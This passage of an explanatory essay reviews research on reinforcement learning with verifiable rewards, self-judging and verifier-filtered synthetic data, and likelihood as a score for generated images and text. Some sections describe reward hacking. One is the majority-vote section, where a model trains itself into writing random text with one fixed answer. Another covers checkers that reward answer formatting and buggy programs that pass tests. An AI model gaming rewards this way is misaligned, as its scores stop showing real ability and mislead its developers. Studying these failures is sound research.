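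A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, so lucky guesses explain little of the base model's lead there.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the success rate is probably near one in eight, which would put pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 noticeably, but it still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions. In one of their experiments, continuing from the 5th to the 20th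 pass through the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses in problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one is sampled.

Chen and colleagues found that during training a model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, which lowers the probability of the wrong answers it has tried, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. A refined version raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger tests, it stayed within half a point of the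 base model. It prevented the losses, but the evidence that it improved much on the base model is weak.

Other work from 2026 mostly suggests that short training runs on familiar kinds of problem make a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all of them. Short runs mostly taught the expected answer format, although 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the format did not count. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model across 13 checkpoints, as pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue that the model had the knowledge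 from the start, which fits its high initial pass@256. However, the range of problems it could solve grew slightly, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiments it shrank.

Greater reliability can matter a great deal on long tasks, because a program that passes most of its tests can still be useless. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model's failures on large programming jobs before training were mostly near misses, with the median failed run passing 86% of the tests for the required change. After training, the model completed some of these jobs, possibly without any new skill, and its median run took 98 steps instead of 150.

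### Longer training and rare successes

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that most experiments stop too soon or use problems that are too familiar. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming puzzles that the base model never solved. Rewarding only complete solutions had no effect, as expected from the arithmetic of GRPO. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later required it to pass them all. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before the model suddenly learned to solve nearly all the puzzles. Without an intermediate step of this kind, even elaborate methods can fail. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four such methods on a task where the base model never found a correct answer, and the model learned nothing from any of them. All four worked on an easier version that the model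 initially solved about 20% of the time.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task where they could check every step. A small transformer learned from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, one rule at a time. It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, too few for the step-by-step method on most test problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 17.5% of these problems within 1,024 attempts and none of the hardest two fifths. Afterwards, it solved problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, though its earlier training had never shown it such a step.

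The same happened with Qwen3-4B, a language model that was first taught to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, whereas before it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases. This is good evidence that the models learned new methods, but the token limit exaggerates the gain, because the original models might have solved many of the same problems slowly if they had been allowed more tokens. The small transformer also developed the new methods reliably only if its earlier training had contained chains of successive reductions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion, reporting 13 internal features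 that became associated with reasoning only during training, but their appearance does not show that the model could solve anything new.

Whether training discovers a rare method may depend largely on how often it sees the method work. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They varied how often the models had seen anyone switch in time. Before each run of reinforcement learning, they calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win:

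expected successful groups = number of groups × (1 − (1 − w)^N),

where N is the number of attempts per group and w is the chance that one attempt wins this way, taken here as equal for all problems. Across 400 runs, about 10 expected successful groups gave a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch, 35 gave even odds and 80 gave nine in ten.

For example, suppose the rare method succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a run has 6,400 groups of 16 attempts. The expected number of successful groups is about 10, so the run will probably fail. It will probably succeed with eight times as many groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw such a change in their puzzles. When switching was rare, none of 90 runs learned it with the original amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much. The unsuccessful runs reduced the probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.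 These are toy models, and the threshold of 35 changes with the training recipe, but the mechanism accounts for both sides of the dispute, since short runs lose rare solutions that longer runs can find and make routine.

AlphaZero shows why a small initial chance of producing a solution should not count as already having the ability. A network with random weights gives every legal sequence of moves some probability, including perfect games, but nobody would say that it can already play chess. Likewise, a language model that would find a solution once in a billion attempts has no useful ability to solve the problem. The more important difference between chess and theorem proving is how often an untrained network succeeds. In self-play, it faces an equally weak opponent, so one side often wins by chance and the network can learn from the result. Chance does not provide such early successes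 on difficult theorems, which is why AlphaProof and Absolute Zero rely on networks that learned from human text.

### Where the rule is itself a proxy

A rule can be exact and still check something other than what people want. In mathematics, the checker often tests only the final answer. The reward that Abdulsalam and colleagues used also ignored whether the intermediate steps were valid, and some invalid steps led to the correct answer. Rejection sampling copied these steps with the rest of the successful solution, so many of the shortcuts it learned were invalid. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer invalid shortcuts, which Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute to the comparison with failed attempts at the same problem. An invalid step that is more common among the failures becomes less probable, even if it occasionally precedes a correct answer. A checker that reads the answer from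 a box also rewards putting the answer in a box, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain from short training runs to this.

Tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct and another 30% have a fault that shows up on one input in ten. Each of these faulty programs has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing 20 random tests, so about 42% of the programs that pass are faulty. If every round uses the same 20 tests, later rounds cannot remove these programs and may make them more common. Zhao and colleagues reduce one version of this problem by showing the model only half of the input-output examples and testing its program on the rest, so that a program that merely lists the known answers fails. Even complete tests of behaviour would not measure qualities such as readability, and a project's maintainers may still reject code that passes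 its tests.

A proof checker reliably verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or model has to write that statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation of a problem about differences can produce a statement that is false or much easier than the original. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports a 60% first-attempt success rate for AlphaProof's translation model. Translation errors matter less for training than for solving a particular problem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement can still teach useful techniques but doesn't solve the original problem.

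## Selecting outputs with an imperfect judge, or with the model itself

Most of what people want from a model can't be checked exactly, but a training loop can rely on a judge that is sometimes wrong. The judge may be a person, another model or the model in training. A model can improve by judging its own work if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them.

### The generation-verification gap

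Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference in seven families of language models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then scored them, and the researchers kept the answers whose scores passed a threshold. The generation-verification gap is

accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers.

Measuring the gap requires no training, so the measurement excludes gains from learning the answer format, which are commonly mistaken for gains in ability. When Song and colleagues trained models on the accepted answers, the accuracy of two models rose by more than the gap because they had also learned the required format.

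On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every scoring method, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score. Song and colleagues also had models judge one another. The gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger writer, since better writers make subtler mistakes. When a model judges its own work, improving as a writer therefore makes its judging harder.

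The gap was close to zero on trivia. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgments changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Checking a finished sudoku grid is in principle much easier than filling one in, but this helps only if the model can do the check. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own grids, while the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%.

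Repeating the process shrank the gap almost to zero on school mathematics within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to answer correctly in one attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models could not identify their own rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones.

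Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it, and in most of them further training closed this gap. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to produce the facts sooner than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed the answer to a question and trained on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, so a judge in that state would let outdated answers through.

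Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If it were equally good at rejecting its own mistakes, filtering would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 87%. But a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible, which may be why Song and colleagues found so little gain on trivia.

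### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can benefit from its own judgement without gaining new information. In what the paper calls sharpening, training moves probability towards the answers the model already rates highest, until it gives them at the first attempt. The rating could be a written verdict or the agreement among several answers. The paper's theory uses the simplest rating, the probability the original model assigns to the whole answer.

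Training a model to prefer answers it already finds probable can help because a language model chooses one token at a time and can miss its most likely answer. Suppose it starts with "A" 60% of the time, then splits evenly between two endings, and starts with "B" 40% of the time, always with the same ending. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces an "A" answer with a probability of 30% and misses the "B" answer, which has a probability of 40%. Finding the most likely answer can require an enormous search, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. If training raises the most likely answer's probability above 50%, choosing the most likely token at each step is certain to find it.

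Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers to each problem, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning the model on those. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% relative to the original model choosing the most likely token at each step. The gain was 12% on logic questions and only 2% on school mathematics. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, which could only be chosen using the correct answers.

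Sharpening has two limits. First, the model has to produce the best answer before it can learn to repeat it. If that answer has a probability of one in 1,000, the method needs on the order of 1,000 samples to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities can avoid needing this many samples in general, although reinforcement learning that explores deliberately can do better for some kinds of model.

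The second is that the highest-rated answer has to be a good one. When GPT-3.5 picked the most probable of its answers to school mathematics problems, having more answers to choose from could make the results worse. Short answers tend to be more probable, and they leave out the reasoning that leads to the correct result.

### Where repeated filtering leads

A judge from outside the model can add information, but it also brings its own errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when such a judge filters the data round after round. Their model is linear regression, in which

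y = xᵀθ* + noise,

and the task is to estimate the unknown coefficients θ*. The first estimate comes from real data. In each later round, the current model generates new values of y, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the next model learns only from the accepted ones. The verifier has its own belief about the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a pair (x, y) if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here r sets how far a value may differ from the verifier's belief, and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The model receives only the yes-or-no verdicts, not θ_c.

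Yi and colleagues choose the values of x so that the problem splits into separate estimates of a single average. Take numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and let the verifier accept any number within a fixed interval. After one round, the expected squared error is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀,

where n₀ is the number of real data points and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The quantities m₁, m₂ and m₃ describe the true bell curve after cutting it off at the ends of the interval: m₁ is how far its mean shifts, m₂ its variance and m₃ its asymmetry. Without synthetic data, the error would be 1/n₀.

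The first term is sampling noise, which disappears as synthetic data increase. The second is the bias that the verifier adds. The third is mostly what remains of the original error, which filtering shrinks because m₂ is always below 1. For example, if the true mean is 0 and the interval runs from −1 to 1, then m₁ and m₃ are zero and m₂ is 0.29. With 100 real numbers and unlimited synthetic ones, the typical error falls from 0.100 to 0.029.

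Yi and colleagues then prove that each further round closes at least a fixed proportion of the remaining distance between the expected estimate and the verifier's belief. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate converges to θ_c, regardless of where the truth lies. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but to the same value. The table applies their formulas to an interval of width 2 with the true mean at 0 and unlimited synthetic data.

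| Centre of the accepted interval | Typical error from 100 real numbers | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unbiased) | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.05 (mildly biased) | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| 0.12 (mildly biased) | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 (strongly biased) | 0.100 | 0.215 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

With an unbiased verifier, the error keeps falling. With a small bias, the error soon levels off, but the gain lasts. With a bias of 0.12, the first round helps, but the second leaves the model worse than it was before any synthetic training. With a strong bias, the model gets worse from the first round. In all four cases, the share of numbers that the verifier accepts rises towards 68%, so the training score does not show the difference.

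The theorem requires a verifier that rejects errors in both directions. Yi and colleagues show that if it rejects only numbers that are too high, the estimate eventually falls below any limit. A judge that marks down short answers but never long ones would similarly push the model towards ever longer answers.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study an unbiased verifier, which accepts any answer within a distance δ of the true value. They find that some randomness in the generated answers helps. If the model's answers hardly vary, those that pass come mainly from cases where it was already accurate, and the model learns little from them. Too much randomness makes the accepted answers noisier and reduces their number.

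Stricter filtering, meaning a smaller δ, does not always reduce error. When training updates all the parameters and enough samples pass the filter, the error inherited from the first model shrinks roughly with the fourth power of δ divided by the size of the random variation, so halving δ can cut that error to about a sixteenth. But when training updates only some of the parameters, as developers often do to save computation, the error can fall and then rise again as δ shrinks, because the frozen parameters still contain errors and fewer samples remain to average them out.

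Sheen and Zhou also cite *Escaping Collapse* (2025), in which Amin and colleagues study weak supervision from outside the model. But Yi and colleagues note that its analysis assumes a reliable measure of quality, so it doesn't cover biased judges.

### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested their theory on an image generator trained on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, and a verifier kept the 10% for each digit that it rated most likely to be real. They measured the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The best retrained model reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits deteriorated badly.

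The verifier, however, had been trained on 60,000 real images, and its verdicts passed some of that information to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and the weaker ones led to an early plateau or even a decline. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID. The experiment shows that a generator can recover much of what a verifier has learned from more real data through yes-or-no verdicts alone, but it doesn't show that synthetic data can replace the real images.

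Yi and colleagues found a less favourable result on a second measure, a standard upper bound on the model's likelihood loss for real digits. In similar runs of 50 rounds, this bound improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened and ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator that had learned from all the real images. Meanwhile, the FID kept improving and the digits looked sharper. Yi and colleagues suspect that the verifier rejected too many harder-to-generate digits, so the model may have lost unusual handwriting while its typical digits improved.

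Their third test extended Feng and colleagues' news-summary experiment to 15 rounds. They first trained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of the human examples. In each round, they then trained it on the eighth of its own summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its score on new articles rose and then levelled off, while a model trained on all its own summaries made no real progress. The filter again needed a human summary of every article, and the score measured the same word overlap, so it may have missed a loss of quality in other respects.

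### Rewarding the majority answer

Without an outside judge, a model can use agreement among its own answers as a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common result and 0 otherwise. They then updated the model with reinforcement learning and used the updated model's answers to find the most common result for each problem in the next batch.

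At its peak, accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data was about twice that of the original model. With two of the three training sets, the peak roughly matched that of training on the correct answers. The third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy with DAPO kept pace with training on the correct answers at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level that correct answers eventually produced, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

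As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This maximises the reward. If the most common answer to a hard problem appears in 30% of attempts, serious attempts receive an average reward of 0.3, while giving the same answer to every problem receives 1. Training on correct answers would never favour the fixed answer, because it is wrong for nearly every problem.

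A milder failure can occur before that. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that continued training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, this helps where the majority is right and hurts where it is wrong. But learning from one problem can change the votes on another, so the first model's majority votes do not set an exact ceiling on accuracy.

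Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This works, but it reintroduces outside information.

The choice of model matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models under several weak forms of supervision, including rewards that the model derives from its own outputs. Qwen models, which were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, improved on new mathematics and science problems. Llama models' training reward rose faster, but they improved little on new problems and often reached the right answer through steps that did not support it.

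In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a faster rise in reward went with a smaller gain in ability, even when the reward was based on correct answers. Trained on eight problems, a Llama model came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps and had gained 11 percentage points on a standard mathematics test. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 30 points. After further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a Llama model also improved under the weaker rewards. Shafayat and colleagues had used a Qwen model with a trillion extra tokens of mathematical pretraining, so their early gains may not carry over to models without that pretraining.

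Newer methods are designed to catch the failure earlier. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) describes two. TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. Co-Rewarding compares answers to related versions of a question and uses a teacher that changes slowly. The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

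### A judge that moves with the model

Li and colleagues trained a judge on its own verdicts, and it ended up rejecting nearly everything. Its task was to decide whether a response met the user's requirements, such as being concise or following a particular format. In the version that failed, it had to infer those requirements from the conversation. The failure was hard to notice from inside the training loop because the judge's criticisms were plausible in each round and each small change in strictness looked reasonable.

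In the bell curve example, such a loop would mean re-centring the accepted interval on the model's latest estimate every round. The accepted numbers would then fall evenly on both sides of that estimate, so the verifier would not pull it towards the truth or any other fixed point. Random errors would accumulate as they do without a verifier, and nothing would correct a consistent tendency, such as growing a little stricter each round.

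Li and colleagues support keeping the judge fixed by citing an Anthropic system for long software tasks, in which one agent did the work and another, unchanging agent evaluated it. The system did much better than a single agent that did both. But it also separated the judge from the writer, so the comparison doesn't show how much keeping the judge fixed helped. A fixed judge also keeps its mistakes, and Yi and colleagues' theorem implies that a model trained in the loop for long enough will learn them. To keep the model improving, developers have to correct the judge from time to time with information that neither the judge nor the model already has.

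## Likelihood as a score for images and text

Likelihood is the easiest score to use in a training loop because most language models and many image generators can calculate or estimate the probability of any output without a person or a second model. Developers can raise likelihood by changing either the model or the outputs, and the results are very different.

### Fitting a model and searching for outputs

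To fit a model, developers choose parameters θ that maximise

the average of log p_θ(x) over real examples x.

To search a model, they keep θ fixed and look for the output x that maximises

log p_θ(x).

In fitting, the data stay the same, and the model can raise their probability only by lowering that of other outputs, because all the probabilities sum to one. With unlimited data, the average equals

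−(entropy of the data) − KL(data‖model).

Because the data's entropy does not depend on the model, a higher average log-likelihood always means a smaller KL divergence, and the average reaches its maximum only when the model matches the data distribution exactly. This maximum does not limit the likelihood of individual outputs, so a search can find outputs that are far more likely under the model than any real example. Their high scores are not evidence that they resemble the data.

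On average, a model gains nothing by training on its own unselected output. If a training loop has no real data and likelihood is its only score, it therefore has to search for and favour outputs to which the model already assigns high likelihood.

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, illustrates the problem with a slightly biased coin, whose most probable sequence of tosses is the favoured side every time. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times, a run of 100 heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so in practice nobody will ever see the most probable sequence.

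### The most likely point in 3,072 dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose a model treats each number as an independent draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log-density of an image x is then

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the centre, the image whose numbers are all zero. The density peaks at the centre. In a typical sample, however, ‖x‖² is close to 3,072, because it is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each. The typical distance is therefore √3,072, or about 55. Almost all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, and their log-density is about 1,536 nats below the peak. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

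Samples miss the peak because the region around it has so little volume. A thin shell at a distance of 55.4 from the centre has about e^1,535 times lower density than an equally thin shell at a distance of 1, but its volume is 55.4^3,071 times larger, or about e^12,330. If zero stands for medium grey, the most likely image is a plain grey square, while every sample looks like coloured static. This happens even when the model describes the static perfectly, so training error is not the cause.

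Picking the most likely of a few samples has a much smaller effect than a full search. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so the most likely of 50 is typically about 87 nats above average. Even the most likely of a million is only about 180 nats above average and still 52 units from the centre. But the effect accumulates if each new model is fitted to the more likely half of its predecessor's samples. The variance then falls by about 2% per round, even with unlimited samples, and halves after 34 rounds.

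Choosing outputs with a typical likelihood instead of the highest does not solve the problem. Theis points out that in the bell-curve example, a typical likelihood only fixes the distance from the centre. Changing the contrast of almost any photograph could move it to that distance, and it would still look nothing like static. Density also depends on how the data are expressed. If x follows an exponential distribution, values near zero have the highest density, but if the same data are written as y = e^(−x), all values of y have equal density. The most likely image can therefore change with the scale used for its pixels. Text does not have this problem because its probabilities are not densities.

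Theis proposes a different measure of how unrealistic an output is:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. Under a fair coin, every sequence of 100 tosses has a first term of 100 bits. If a program of 20 bits can print 100 heads, that sequence scores 80, which is suspicious. An irregular sequence needs a program of about 100 bits and scores about zero. Nobody can compute K in general, so this is a guide for designing practical measures and not a usable score.

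*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) found that the probability of real images, unlike that of static, varies widely with their content. This conflicts with the common assumption that high-dimensional data all have nearly the same log-density. The bell-curve example explains how the most likely output can differ from every sample, but it does not predict which real images a model will assign a high probability to.

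### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

A better fit does not guarantee better samples either. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, showed this with simple constructions. Let p be an excellent model of images and q a generator of white noise, and combine them as

0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x).

This model produces noise 99% of the time. Yet its log-likelihood on any image is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of p, because the mixture gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that p gives it. On 32-by-32 colour images, this gap is about 0.002 bits per dimension (colour value), too small to notice in results rounded to two decimal places. Differences between real models can be thousands of nats per image.

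To show the reverse, Theis and colleagues place a very narrow bell curve around each training image. Every sample is then a training image with invisible noise, so it looks perfect. But new images lie far from all the training images, so the model gives them an extremely low likelihood. If these near-copies replace the white noise in the mixture above, the model has both high likelihood and convincing samples, even though 99% of its output is memorised.

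The mixture with white noise is still useful for some tasks, such as completing a real photograph when part of it is given. It relies almost entirely on p for this, because the visible part is far more probable under p than under the noise. Similarly, a language model that writes gibberish in 99% of its documents could have a loss only 0.007 bits per token higher, on documents of 1,000 tokens, than the same model without the gibberish. It could still answer questions well after reading a few ordinary words. This supports premise A4 for fitting, since a better fit to real data can improve a model's abilities even when its unprompted samples are poor.

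No ordinary training procedure produces such extreme mixtures, so the constructions prove only that a model can do well on likelihood and badly on sample quality, or the reverse. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people more often mistook samples for real images when the models had higher likelihoods. The experiment used small image patches, and all of its models had been trained to maximise likelihood. Likelihood may therefore be a reasonable guide to sample quality among similar models.

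### What the most likely images look like

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched trained diffusion models for images with high likelihood. A diffusion model usually adds a little randomness at each step as it removes noise. Their method generates normally up to a chosen noise level, then follows a path without randomness towards images with high likelihood. The path ends exactly at the most likely image only if the data follow a bell curve, but the method also worked well on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the image it found was more likely than all 512 ordinary samples at every noise level tested.

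The most likely images looked worse than ordinary ones. Starting the search at a high noise level produced blank images. Starting at a moderate level produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and starting at a low level produced blurry pictures. Karczewski and colleagues found similar results with larger models of faces, churches and general photographs.

They also found that blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and that stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the estimated log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.97 with the amount of information in the image, measured by compressed file size, so images with smaller files tended to have higher likelihoods. Six sevenths of these images were blurred, which widened the range and probably strengthened the correlation. Even so, a training loop that kept the images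 with the highest likelihood would favour blurred images over detailed ones.

The pattern also appears outside diffusion models. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their estimated density under several kinds of network. Smooth images with plain backgrounds ranked highest and cluttered ones lowest. The rankings from four of the networks correlated at 0.58 to 0.90 with how well the images compress. A fifth, DINOv2, did not show the pattern on these small images but did on larger ones.

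Assigning a high density to simple images can be correct. There are far more ways to photograph a forest than a clear sky, so each forest picture can be less likely even if forests are more common. But Lu and colleagues retrained three networks on only the lowest-density tenth of the training images, which were the most complex, and the new rankings still correlated with the originals at 0.80 or higher. After training on a single complex image, two of the networks still ranked simple images first, while the third mostly gave higher rankings to images that resembled the training image. The preference for simple images therefore comes partly from the networks and not just from the data.

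*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* tested likelihood directly as a selector.

The 2025 paper started with 12,000 generated images and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. The selected images were no better than a random 10,000 by three measures of image quality, and the likeliest ones mostly had clean, simple backgrounds. Discarding a sixth of the images is mild selection, but a useful score should have produced some improvement.

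### Likelihood and image quality in trained models

The search results concern single outputs. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether models that fit real images better also generate better ones. It compares VDM, an existing diffusion model trained for likelihood, with EDM, one trained for image quality. It also tests a combination in which EDM removes most of the noise and VDM removes the rest. Lower numbers are better throughout the table. ImageNet32 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

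| Model | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet32, bits per dimension | ImageNet32, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDM (likelihood) | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| EDM (image quality) | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| Combined, best setting | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.57 bits per dimension between VDM and EDM adds up to about 1,750 bits per image. EDM is therefore far worse at predicting real photographs, yet the images it generates have a much better FID. The combined model matches or beats the better of the two on every measure, so likelihood and image quality do not have to conflict.

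Esfandiari and colleagues attribute this to the different noise levels that matter for each score. Likelihood depends heavily on exact pixel values, which a diffusion model determines in its last steps, when the remaining noise is almost invisible. The picture's overall structure, which matters more to a viewer, emerges earlier. Likelihood can therefore improve by hundreds of bits through changes in detail that viewers don't notice.

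Further progress on likelihood has brought little visible benefit. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and also reports that better likelihood often came with a slightly worse FID, while the samples looked the same. FID does not involve human raters, so it is only a proxy for perceived quality. An earlier paper that did use human judgement, *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022), found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates did not match people's judgements of which images were typical of the data.

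### The likelihood trap in text

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) compared likelihood directly with human ratings of text in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations of short passages. The continuations covered a wide range of likelihoods under GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. Each point on their curve averages only five sentences, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

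For one passage about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-likelihood of −74. Another continuation, which soon began repeating the passage word for word, had a log-likelihood of −14, making it e⁶⁰ times as probable. Very unlikely continuations were nonsense. Likelihood could therefore be used to identify bad text but not to pick the best.

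Fewer than 0.5% of the texts GPT-2 produced by ordinary sampling had a likelihood above the turning point. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that favoured likely texts but discarded any above that point. In a larger study with nearly 10,000 samples, it still did poorly against methods that choose one token at a time. When quality mattered most, the best method was nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.

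In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) suggest that good text carries about as much information as people expect. Text with much less is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. The information in a text is −log p(x), and its average over a model's samples is the model's entropy. They collected ratings of stories and summaries written by people and by models. The best-rated texts had information close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated tended to have much less. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than the others. But the coin and bell-curve examples show that an output can have a typical likelihood without being good.

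Model errors make the problem worse. Meister and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which the most probable translation was often an empty string. Suppose a model gives each correct word of a 30-word translation a probability of 90%. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the model mistakenly gives an empty translation a probability of 5%, an exhaustive search for the most probable translation will return the empty one. A less thorough search that chooses one word at a time would find the correct translation.

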